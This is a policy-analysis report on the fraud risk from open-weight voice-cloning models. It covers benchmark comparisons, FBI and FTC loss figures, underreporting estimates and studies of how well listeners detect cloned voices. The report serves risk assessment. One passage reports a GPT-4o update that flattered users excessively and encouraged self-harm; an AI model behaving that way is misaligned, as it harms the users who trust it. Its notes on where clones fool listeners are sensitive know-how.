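Published tests give little evidence that closed services sound much better than open models. If closed services did sound much better, criminals would have a reason to prefer them, and open releases would matter less.

In *Voxtral TTS*, native speakers in a blind test preferred Voxtral's voice clones to those from ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons, ranging from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish, with English at 60.8%. These results are weaker evidence about open weights than they seem. Flash v2.5 was not the strongest closed competitor, since Voxtral won only 35 to 37% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS in a separate test of preset voices. The public Voxtral files also lack the voice encoder, so nobody can download the full system that produced the clones.

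VibeVoice is a better example. Peng and colleagues had 24 people listen to eight long conversations from each of six models, about six hours of audio per person, and rate them for realism, richness and preference. The larger VibeVoice averaged 3.76, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.66 and ElevenLabs v3 alpha at 3.40. Each model received 192 ratings that typically varied by about a point, so the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 0.10. VibeVoice's lead over Gemini is about that size and is weak evidence that listeners prefer it. Its 0.36 lead over ElevenLabs is stronger evidence.

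Kyutai used software instead of listeners to compare speaker similarity on 15 English news articles. The table shows both sets of results. Kyutai's scores are out of 100, and the two similarity columns come from different tests, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

| Model | Weights | Listener average (Peng and colleagues) | Similarity (Peng and colleagues) | Similarity (Kyutai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
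| VibeVoice-7B | Open | 3.76 | 0.692 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 3.66 | – | – |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | Closed | 3.40 | 0.623 | – |
| Higgs Audio V2 | Open | 2.99 | 0.543 | – |
| CSM | Open | 2.89 | 0.685 | 82.5 |
| Kyutai TTS | Open, without the voice encoder | – | – | 77.1 |
| Chatterbox | Open | – | – | 70.3 |
| Dia | Open | – | 0.541 | 69.7 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | Closed | – | – | 57.4 |
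| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | Closed | – | – | 48.3 |
| Orpheus | Open | – | – | 34.6 |

Four of the five open models in Kyutai's comparison copied the voice more closely than either ElevenLabs model. Developers ran all of these tests on their own products, so the results should be treated with caution, but three separate teams found that at least one open model could match or beat ElevenLabs. Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, VibeVoice would probably count as level with the best closed models, and the scheme calls for standardised tests before such a model is released. There seems to be no standardised test for the misuse of voice models.

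These results are weak evidence about fraud. One reason is that similarity scores and listener ratings do not always match. CSM had the best similarity score in Kyutai's table and nearly equalled VibeVoice in Microsoft's, yet listeners rated it lowest of the six models. Peng and colleagues did not ask their listeners whether a clone sounded like the real person, and Gemini used its default voices because it could not copy one in that test. The listeners also knew they were judging synthetic speech, and no one was trying to deceive them.

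The recordings were also better than many that a criminal would have. The Voxtral test used high-quality audio of two well-known speakers in each language. *RVCBench* (2026) measured cloning in noisy settings with several speakers. VibeVoice's similarity fell from 0.41 when the noise was 10 decibels below the voice (a tenth of its power) to 0.18 when it was 5 decibels above. The quality rating barely changed, from 3.42 to 3.35, so the model still produced decent speech that sounded less like the target. But a phone line removes much of the detail that would reveal a clone. Tests on clean audio could therefore overstate the danger when a criminal has a poor clip, and understate it when the clip is good and the clone is heard over the phone.

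### What a host can do after release

With quality roughly equal, the main difference between open and hosted models is that a host can still control its model once people start misusing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to its chat model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month.

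A company that hosts a voice-cloning model can see the reference clip and the script. If a new account clones the voices of forty strangers and uses each one to say that the speaker is in jail, the company has good reason to close the account. If police recover a recording of a scam call, the company may be able to identify the account that made it by matching the recording to a request in its logs.

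How much these powers reduce harm depends on how hosts use them. A trace that ends at a throwaway email address is useless, and a banned user can soon return if a new account requires only another address. Hosts also have to distinguish criminals from legitimate customers whose requests look similar, such as the producer of a crime drama. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining its safeguards. Hosting can still reduce harm despite the weak checks of 2025, because hosts can improve them.

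Open release also makes the harm harder to measure, because nobody receives the usage records. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at abuse of comparable hosted models instead. That would give some idea of common scams, but it could easily miss the most careful criminals, who have the strongest reason to avoid a service that keeps logs.

### Small steps that add up

A developer can honestly report that each new model adds little harm beyond the last one, while total harm keeps growing. If every release raises yearly harm by 3%, an assessor might reasonably approve each one, but twenty releases raise it by 81% (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). If ten models are equally good, removing any one changes nothing, so the formula gives each an added harm of zero, even though removing all ten might prevent a great deal of fraud.

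*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to judging an open release against the developer's previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope". A developer can take a closed model offline if it turns out to be dangerous, but an open model stays in the baseline permanently and makes its successor look harmless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to unclear baselines. Some assessments compare against a world without modern AI and others against a world that already contains the riskiest models available, and developers do not consistently say which they mean.

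Voice models fit this pattern. VoiceCraft copied voices noticeably better than XTTS v2, and later releases added longer speech, more languages and cloning on an ordinary laptop. Few of these steps look alarming compared with the previous one, but nothing a criminal could download in 2022 came close to today's models.

AI companies have a reply in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen general-purpose developers with such policies took rivals' models into account in some way. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, relaxing its own protections would add only a small risk. OpenAI made a similar case, but promised to stay more protective than the rival and to acknowledge the change publicly. This is the futility argument again,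 and it has some force.

Williams and colleagues answer that total harm stays level only if it does not grow with the number of users and the models are not more dangerous in combination. Both conditions look doubtful for voice cloning. An easier program brings in more casual users, and a cloner is more useful to a fraudster who also has a language model that can improvise the conversation. Williams and colleagues also point out that no airline would persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

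CFG's *Beyond the binary* instead proposes opening advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated, regardless of what has already been released. That standard fits voice cloning badly because restoring a patient's voice and copying a stranger's without consent are the same operation on different recordings, so no test of the model alone could show that it is safe. Applied strictly, the rule would block nearly every voice-cloning model, including those that add nothing to what people can already download.

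It seems better to measure added harm twice, once against the best tools available at release and once against a fixed earlier date, such as 2022. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* holds that the increase is usually the right thing to measure for harms that predate AI, as fraud does, provided the baseline is clearly defined. The comparison with current tools shows whether withholding this particular model would help. The comparison with the earlier date would show whether voice cloning as a whole has become a bigger problem, even when no single release is to blame. Withholding one more model would do little to reduce that larger harm. Reducing it requires defences that work whichever model the caller used.

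## What fraud records show about cloned voices

The formula for added harm starts with victims' yearly losses to scams that use a cloned voice. The nearest to an official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes public reports of online crime. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI had not published such a breakdown before, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

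The "AI" total includes chat-generated messages, fake social media profiles and forged identity documents as well as voices, with no separate figure for each.

### How the FBI decides that AI was involved

People file complaints describing what happened to them. Analysts at the centre review the complaints "as appropriate" and give each one a single crime type, such as investment fraud, and an adjusted loss. A complaint can also carry "descriptors", labels for the medium or tool behind the crime. The "AI Related" descriptor means only that the complaint contains a reference to artificial intelligence. The definition does not require a recording, a forensic test or the name of a program.

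This rule misses some AI fraud and counts some fraud that involved no AI. If a grandmother sends $9,000 to someone using a clone of her grandson's voice but assumes the caller was a good mimic, her loss does not appear in the AI figures. If a man loses his savings to a fake "AI trading bot", his loss probably does appear, even if the scammers used no AI. Some victims of a human impersonator on a bad line will also blame AI because they have read about voice cloning in the news.

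The FBI's tables also leave many complaints without a crime type, although each should have exactly one. The AI-related complaints listed by type add up to only 13,496, about 60% of the total, and their losses to $799 million. That leaves about $95 million of AI-related losses without a crime type, much more than the figure for distress scams. The table for all complaints has a similar gap, with types for 768,452 out of just over a million. Perhaps analysts never assign a type to many of the smaller complaints, but the FBI does not explain the difference.

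### Where the losses fall

The table shows the crime types that matter most for voice cloning, and two others for comparison. The last column gives the AI-related share of all losses the FBI recorded for each type.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
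| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, with an average of about $145,000 per complaint. The FBI describes scammers who use chat generators to hold thousands of slightly different conversations, and "investment clubs" that advertise with fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives. Only the fake endorsements need a cloned voice, and there is no figure for how much of the $632 million they brought in.

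The FBI also reports that investment scams cost victims over $8 billion in total, and takes this as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the figures don't show it, because the other $8 billion could just as easily come from scams that didn't use AI, or used it only for minor tasks such as correcting spelling.

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive, employee or supplier to get a company to send them money. The $30 million includes both AI-written emails and cloned voices on the phone, again with no separate figures for each. Employment fraud includes cases in which someone disguises their voice in an online job interview, possibly with a deepfake. The FBI thinks these applicants usually want access to a company's computer network, so the dollar losses are a poor measure of the damage.

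The FBI counts distress scams under confidence and romance fraud. It puts their losses at "over $5 million", about 0.6% of the AI-related total, but does not say how many complaints that represents or whether the figure covers only scams involving AI. For romance scams it specifies losses with "a likely AI-nexus", while for distress scams it says only that victims claimed over $5 million. If that figure includes distress scams without a cloned voice, the losses from cloning are smaller. Retellings tend to drop this caution. SecureWorld's *FBI*, a trade-press article on the figures, describes the AI link in romance scams as "confirmed" rather than "likely".

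People aged 60 and over lose the most per AI-related complaint, about $112,000 on average. They filed 14% of these complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, or $352 million. Very little of that came from distress scams, such as phone calls that panic a grandparent, which are how people usually picture AI fraud. Recorded losses to those scams total only about $5 million across all ages.

### How much goes unreported

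The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports separately from the FBI, and its total for 2025 was $16 billion. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts the investment scams in the FTC's figures at $7.9 billion, the largest category. Impersonation scams cost consumers $2.95 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Reports Surge in Consumers' Losses to Impersonation Scams*. These figures sort scams by the story the criminal told, so they don't separate scams that used a cloned voice from those that didn't. Some victims report to both agencies, so adding the FTC's totals to the FBI's would count their losses twice.

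A national total for 2026 will not be available for some time, since the FBI released its 2025 report only in April 2026. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026), published on 1 December, still used the 2025 count of about 22,000 complaints.

Most victims tell neither agency. Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,173 American adults for *United States of Scams* (2026). Of the scams they described from 2025, 55% were reported to a bank or other financial institution, 10% to the FTC and 7% to federal law enforcement. Among people who told nobody, 75% said the victim did not expect a report to recover the money, and 58% said uncertainty about where to report was a factor.

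Analysts adjust for underreporting by multiplying the reported losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) starts from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of 7.1, which would raise AI-related losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The federation notes that some studies found reporting rates of 4 to 5%, which would give a multiplier of 20 to 25.

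This method exaggerates the total loss because it uses a multiplier based on the number of victims and so treats unreported losses as if they were as large as reported ones. Gallup found that only 3% of scams under $125 reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 11% of those between $125 and $1,999 and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. The median loss in the survey was $500, while the average complaint to the FBI involved $20,699.

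Comparing dollars with dollars avoids that problem. Gallup estimated that individuals lost $68 billion in 2025, a little over four times what people reported to the FTC. This estimate is also uncertain, because only about 300 of the people surveyed had personally lost money and a few large losses can change the total a lot. For people aged 60 and over, FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors* gives reported losses of $2.4 billion in 2024 and an FTC estimate of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion for actual losses.

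| Basis | True losses as a multiple of reported losses |
|---|---|
| Gallup's total against the FTC's, 2025 | About 4 |
| FTC estimate for people aged 60 and over, 2024 | About 4 to 34 |
| Consumer Federation of America, main estimate | 7.1 |
| Consumer Federation of America, with lower reporting rates | 20 to 25 |

None of these multipliers is specific to voice cloning. Victims of distress scams may be unusually embarrassed, which would raise the multiplier. But they often discover the fraud as soon as they reach the relative who was impersonated, which could lower it, whereas victims of fake investments may not know for months.

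### Why surveys give higher rates

Gallup also asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. That is more than five times the share of FBI complaints that were AI-related. One likely reason is that Gallup asked everyone, whereas the FBI's figure depends on AI coming up in the complaint. The 12% represents only about 60 people, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. The figure also covers written messages and pictures as well as voices.

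Companies that sell security software publish surveys with much higher rates for voice-cloning scams. Much of the difference comes from what a survey asks. In two surveys about scams in general, the figures range from 6% to 51%, depending on whose experience and what period the question covers. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a poll in which 51% of adults personally knew someone who had ever lost money to a scam, and about 30% had themselves given up money or personal information. In Gallup's survey, 24% had personally lost money to a scam at some point in their adult life, 10% said that they or someone in their household had been scammed in 2025, and 6% had been the victim themselves that year.

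A survey will produce a high number if it asks whether you or anyone you know has ever encountered a cloned voice. Attempts are also far more common than losses. In Gallup's survey, 41% of respondents encountered attempted scams every day. People asked about voice cloning also have to guess whether a caller was synthetic, and a company that sells protection has little reason to ask a narrower question. Gallup's survey had industry funding too, including from the security firms Feedzai and Netcraft, but its method was sounder than polling whoever clicks on a link.

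### A worked estimate

We can roughly estimate how much misuse open weights add by combining the FBI's figure for distress scams with two other numbers. The ranges we use for those two numbers are assumptions.

- True losses are 5 to 50 times the reported $5 million.
- Between 5% and 50% of those losses depend on open weights, meaning that they would not have happened if criminals had been limited to hosted services and human callers.

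The two extremes are:

Low: $5 million × 5 × 0.05 = $1.25 million a year

High: $5 million × 50 × 0.50 = $125 million a year

The high figure is a hundred times the low one because each assumption spans a factor of ten. Only the low figure would be small compared with almost any serious benefit of open release.

The top of both ranges looks too high. A multiplier of 50 exceeds even the FTC's upper estimate for older people. A share of 50% would mean that half the losses would disappear without open models, which seems unlikely because Consumer Reports found free commercial services that required users only to tick a box. With the FTC's multipliers of about 4 to 34 and an assumed share of 5% to 20%, the result is roughly $1 million to $34 million.

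This estimate also covers all open voice-cloning models together, not the effect of one more release, and only the United States. It assumes that every distress scam in the $5 million used a cloned voice. If only a fifth did, all the results would be a fifth as large.

Counting fake endorsements in investment scams changes the answer much more than any of the above. The FBI recorded about $160 million in losses to investment clubs in 2025. That figure covers clubs whether or not they used AI, so it is only a stand-in for losses in which a cloned celebrity played a part. The next table applies the original ranges to that figure, and then to all AI-related investment losses.

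| Losses counted | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress scams only | $5 million | $1.25 million | $125 million |
| Distress scams and investment clubs | $165 million | $41 million | $4.1 billion |
| Distress scams and all AI-related investment fraud | $637 million | $159 million | $15.9 billion |

The last high estimate is not believable because it implies true losses of about $32 billion, nearly half of Gallup's estimate for all scams. People are also most likely to report large losses, so a multiplier near 5 suits investment fraud better than one near 50. With a multiplier of 5, the investment-club estimate ranges from $41 million to about $410 million.

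Even that assumes the victims would have kept their money if the voice had been less convincing. A celebrity video may get someone to join a chat group, but the scammers then spend weeks persuading them, mostly in writing, to make larger and larger deposits. Some of those victims would have joined because of a fake news article or a photograph instead.

Open weights may matter more for fake celebrity endorsements than for distress scams, because a hosted service can recognise a famous voice and refuse to copy it, as OpenAI proposed with its "no-go" list in 2024. It has no comparable way to recognise the voice of a private person, such as a victim's grandson. If the major services enforced such lists well, a scammer who wanted a particular celebrity's voice would have a strong reason to download an open model.

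Company fraud also makes the annual figures unstable. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) mentions a February case in which criminals cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. That is over three times the AI-related losses from business email compromise that the FBI recorded in all of 2025, and more than twenty times the figure for distress scams. Open weights could cost victims a few million dollars or over a hundred million in a given year, depending on whether criminals used an open-weight model for a single phone call.

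### Which tools the criminals used

Almost nobody knows how often fraud involves cloned voices. The FBI uses one label for everything related to AI and does not break it down into voice, pictures and text, or by product.

In the best-known political case, the person who made the January 2024 robocalls in President Biden's voice used a commercial cloning service, not an open-weight model. The calls show what customers of a hosted service could do at the time, and are not evidence that open release was to blame.

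The case in Cole's headline is more typical. In October 2026, the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, said that scammers had cloned the voice of one of its officers, Steve Moser, and left a resident a voicemail. They also used his picture. The scam was part of a wave of calls in which callers tell people that they have missed jury duty or face arrest. Cole doesn't identify the tool used in this case or in the bank transfer.

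Some of these calls may not involve cloning. Cole also describes reports of similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania that same week, in which the callers sometimes had voices and tones like those of local officers. The reports did not explicitly mention AI, and a competent impersonator can sound like an officer without software, particularly to a listener who has heard the officer only once or twice.

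*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) names ElevenLabs and Resemble AI as widely used commercial tools, and Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS as open-source software that people often run on their own machines. This describes users in general, and criminals may choose different tools.

Hosted services are probably over-represented among the cases in which investigators identify the voice-cloning tool, because hosted companies can keep records of their users, while the developer of an open model has none. Even if every convicted criminal had used a commercial product, that would not show that open models are harmless. The lack of evidence about open models doesn't show that criminals use them heavily, either.

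Better records would be fairly easy to collect. The FBI could ask complainants whether the caller sounded like someone they knew and whether they kept a recording. Police who seize a scammer's computer could note which speech models were on it. Even a few dozen such cases would narrow the range of 5% to 50% far more than another survey of the public.

### Harms without a dollar figure

Fraud statistics leave out people whose voices were cloned but who lost no money. Sharma and colleagues tried to catalogue the wider range of harm using 569 incidents from the FTC, IC3 and a database of AI incidents; 1,067 reports collected directly from people in the United States; and 2,221 Reddit discussions. The people who reported directly included members of the public, voice actors, internet personalities and political staff.

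The result is a taxonomy, called V.O.I.C.E, of 82 risks in six groups:

- privacy, safety and data protection
- authentication, cybersecurity and espionage
- the integrity and authenticity of information
- individual rights, labour and commercial integrity
- the governance of platforms
- psychological and social harm

The taxonomy is useful for finding harms that a fraud estimate would overlook, but it can't show how common they are, because the team asked about risks that people anticipated as well as those they had encountered, and Reddit users are not a representative sample. The paper also cites earlier work in which 17.2 of 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians were deepfakes. These figures match a well-known dataset for testing detectors, whose makers deliberately gathered both real and fake clips, so they don't measure how much of the audio online is fake.

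Impersonation can do serious damage without any theft. Sharma and colleagues mention a high school athletic director who used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by the school's principal. Such a recording harms the victim's reputation and may lose them their job, and the harm may persist after the recording is exposed as fake. Someone with a grudge and some recordings of a colleague can do this without the help of a criminal organisation.

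Performers face a different problem because they sell the use of their voices. Recordings that narrators and voice actors made for audiobooks or voice assistants, sometimes years ago, can now be used to clone their voices. Sharma and colleagues argue that attackers have an incentive to target people with valuable voices but weak legal protection. Little-known narrators often can't hire lawyers or get a platform's attention as a film star can. They also tend to have many hours of clean speech online, which is ideal for fine-tuning an open model. Anyone who fine-tunes a model this way can share the resulting file, and a client who uses it instead of hiring the narrator doesn't appear in any fraud record.

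Sharma and colleagues also include the use of people's voices, without their consent, in exploitative material, such as material that sexualises children. Open weights probably matter more here than in distress scams, because a company that checks scripts can refuse a sexual one, while the words of most distress scams are not suspicious on their own. The concern Kapoor and colleagues raised about open models and fake intimate images applies here too.

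Financial losses are a poor measure of such harm. In 2025 the FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with losses totaling $9,866. Most of these complaints may well have involved images rather than voices.

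## How well cloned and emotional speech deceives listeners

Fraud records seldom show whether a victim would have hung up on a less convincing voice. Listening experiments give better evidence on this because the researchers know which recordings are real. The results help estimate s, the share of losses that criminals could not have caused with their next-best tool. If a cloned voice persuades people no better than an actor on a poor phone connection, s is small.

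### The same person, or a real one?

To deceive a grandparent on the phone, a cloned voice has to sound like the grandson and also sound human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers living in the United States with ElevenLabs' instant cloning, using two of each speaker's recordings, and recruited 604 listeners online. The clips averaged about five seconds.

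In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same" 100% of the time when both clips were real and came from one speaker, 83% when one clip was a clone, and 11% when the clips came from two people whose voices software had matched as similar.

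That 11% is a rough estimate of how often an impostor with a naturally similar voice could fool listeners without software. It probably understates a good mimic's success, and a victim compares the caller with a memory, not a clip heard seconds earlier. Still, there is other evidence that synthetic speech deceives people better than acting does. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with faked political speeches in which people had more trouble spotting synthetic speech than a voice actor's performance.

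The other 300 listeners took the naturalness test, in which they heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. About a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones.

### How to read the scores

In this test, listeners called 60.8% of the clones fake (the hit rate) and 32.6% of the real voices fake (the false-alarm rate). Accuracy depends on both rates and on the share of clips that are fake, which is about half in most experiments.

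Suppose a listener catches 60% of clones and wrongly doubts 40% of real voices, which gives her 60% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each. She then gets 1,000 calls from apparent relatives, 10 of which are clones. If she judged them as she did in the test, she would catch 6 clones and wrongly doubt 396 genuine calls. In practice, someone who expects a genuine call will want much stronger evidence before doubting it, and will miss more clones as a result.

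Signal detection theory estimates how many more. It measures a listener's ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell them apart at all. The woman's is 0.25 + 0.25, or about 0.5. If her hearing stays the same but she now doubts only 5% of real callers, the formula gives a hit rate of 13%.

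| Her attitude | Clones caught, of 10 | Real callers doubted, of 990 | Calls judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 6 | 396 | 60% |
| More trusting | About 1 | About 50 | 94% |
| Never doubts anyone | 0 | 0 | 99% |

Her accuracy rises as her protection against clones disappears.

The other recordings in a test also affect the scores. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each to test whether clones sound more human than people do, as some AI-generated faces look more human than photographs of real ones. They made the clones with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech per person. The clones sounded about as human as people, but not more so. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real recordings, and the average d′ was 0.10, too low to distinguish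 from zero. In a repeat that added a third type of voice, the figures rose to 70% and 72%.

The third type was ElevenLabs voices that didn't copy a specific person, and listeners labelled only about 40% of those human. They labelled 81% of the real recordings human when these voices were the only fakes in the test, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones.

Barrington and colleagues' averages imply a d′ of about 0.7, much higher than Lavan and colleagues' 0.10, although both teams used the same company's instant cloning. One likely reason is that Lavan and colleagues used only sentences read aloud and edited out breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and cloned clips. This removed cues that listeners say they rely on and that a caller's voice would normally include.

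The largest experiment, an online game, suggests that people have become more suspicious. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players and compared them with a similar game from 2021. Players caught 71.2% of fakes, down slightly from 72.9%, but recognised only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have come to distrust real speech but are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

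The numbers don't quite support the first half of that. More suspicious listeners should catch more fakes as well as doubt more real voices. If players had been as able to tell the two apart as in 2021 (a d′ of about 1.2) and had wrongly doubted real voices as often as in 2026, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. Their d′ fell to about 0.9, so fakes also seem to have become harder to tell from real voices. The two games used different recordings, which could account for some of the change.

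### Open models against commercial ones

Müller and Choong's game included 138 open and commercial systems, grouped by design. One group, language models that generate codec tokens, covers many of the models developers now release openly, including Chatterbox. Another group uses flow matching throughout, as the open model F5-TTS does.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of an open cloner on its own. The researchers tried several open systems, including F5-TTS and VoiceCraft, and found that TorToise made the most faithful copies. They used a point-and-click program to fine-tune it on at least an hour of YouTube audio for each of four newsreaders, then cleaned up the output by hand. Thirty volunteers listened to real samples of the four voices before judging the clips.

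| Experiment | Synthetic voices | Weights | Real clips judged real | Fakes judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | ElevenLabs clones | Closed | 62% | 42% |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | Closed | 67% | 61% |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial systems | Closed | 64% | 61% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | TorToise, fine-tuned | Open | 70% | 63% |
| Müller and Choong | Codec language models | Many open | 64% | 66% |
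| Müller and Choong | Flow-matching models | Includes open models | 64% | 77% |

Only the rows from Müller and Choong compare systems within one experiment. In those rows, the commercial systems were less than five points harder to spot than the codec language models. Each group mixes older and newer models, and the game played the hardest systems more often by design. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.

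TorToise came close to ElevenLabs, but it needed an hour of clean speech per person and a lot of editing. Recordings like that are far easier to find for a newsreader than for most private individuals. All these experiments predate Drama 3 and the other open models of autumn 2026, so they may understate what someone can now do with a short clip.

### Emotion

Strong emotion could make a cloned voice less convincing, because it is harder to synthesise than calm reading. It could also make the voice more convincing, because listeners may pay less attention to flaws.

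Listeners tend to treat emotion as a sign of a real person. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) asked 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners to judge 80 clips, half of them ElevenLabs clones, and to explain some of their answers. The listeners were right 59% of the time on average. They mentioned intonation, pauses, hesitation, breathing, laughter and emotion far more than the pronunciation of particular sounds. Expressive models imitate these features, so the cues become less reliable as the models improve.

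The same experiment compared audiobooks with celebrity interviews, on the theory that spontaneous speech is harder to fake. The results fit that theory in Spanish but not in Japanese. When hearing clones in their own language, Spanish listeners detected 71% of interviews and 51% of audiobooks, while Japanese listeners detected 49% of interviews and 65% of audiobooks.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested speech closer to that of a scam call. The researchers wrote four short scripts about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, and had both human speakers and commercial preset voices deliver each one calmly and urgently. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

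A score that far below 50% suggests that something was odd about the real recordings. The human speakers read from scripts with every "uh" and "um" written in, which may well have sounded artificial. The experiment used two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result could also depend heavily on those four voices. Neither synthetic voice was a clone of a real person, so the experiment shows that a stranger's synthetic voice can pass for human when it sounds urgent, but it does not show whether a cloned voice of a panicking relative would.

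In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tried to influence the moods of 47 listeners before asking them to mark the parts of recordings that they suspected were synthetic. This emotional priming had no overall effect on accuracy. Listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, although they rated its sound quality differently from that of real speech. The priming was mild compared with the distress of being told that a grandson is in jail.

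Studies have not tested how well a clone that sobs or pleads deceives listeners when it is made from a calm recording, which is what a criminal running a distress scam will usually have. Expressive models might also improve most on older ones at producing this kind of clone.

### Familiar voices

Nearly all these listeners were judging strangers, while a distress scam imitates someone the victim knows. The evidence on whether familiarity helps is mixed. San Segundo and colleagues describe a 2015 test in which people did no better than guessing even with famous voices, and a 2021 test in which accuracy reached about 80% for famous speakers. In their own experiment, knowing a celebrity's voice made no significant difference to the Japanese listeners.

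Celebrity voices are a poor substitute for those of family, which people hear in private and in many moods. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) instead played a professor's voice to 102 people, some of whom knew him. The team lowered the sound quality of the real recordings because many everyday recordings, such as phone calls and voice messages, are poor. According to Gohsen and colleagues, listeners recognised the clone in only 37% of cases.

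*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes another study, in which researchers cloned the voices of pairs of friends. The 47 participants rated a clone of their friend's voice as less trustworthy than a real recording, or about the same, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. So friends seem to notice when a clone differs slightly from the real voice. But they were asked to rate impressions such as trustworthiness and competence, not to decide whether they were hearing their real friend.

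### Phone lines and older listeners

A traditional phone line cuts off most sound above about 3.4 kilohertz, which could hide a clone's flaws. Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, tested something similar by removing sound above 4 kilohertz from sentences read by people and by Google's synthetic voices. The 118 listeners distinguished human from synthetic voices about as well with the filter as without it. Separate groups of roughly 60 and 56 people heard the two versions, so the test could have missed a small effect. It also didn't include the compression and dropouts of a mobile call, and Google's voices were older and not clones.

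Background noise may even help criminals who use cloned voices. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports an experiment in which listeners understood 67.5% of the words from cloned voices through static, compared with 54.1% from the real speakers. A victim on a bad line could therefore miss a clone's flaws and still follow its instructions.

In Herrmann and Cui's study, listeners aged 54 to 79 were worse at recognising synthetic speech than those aged 22 to 38. The gap was about as large with the high frequencies removed, so loss of high-pitched hearing probably doesn't explain it. In a second experiment with 161 people, those who were better at naming the emotion in a voice were also better at spotting synthetic speech, and the older group did worse at both. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of listeners' age, and neither did Müller and Choong,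 but the latter's comparison stopped at 49. The age gap may be smaller with current clones because younger people have trouble with them too.

### Live calls, and getting the money

Every experiment described so far used recordings. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech, and 83% for clips that combined the two. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. That seems sensible, though nobody in the study spoke to a clone, and the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. In the identity test, longer clips made people more likely to say that two voices belonged to the same person. A long conversation could help a listener notice that a voice is artificial, but it could also make the voice seem more familiar.

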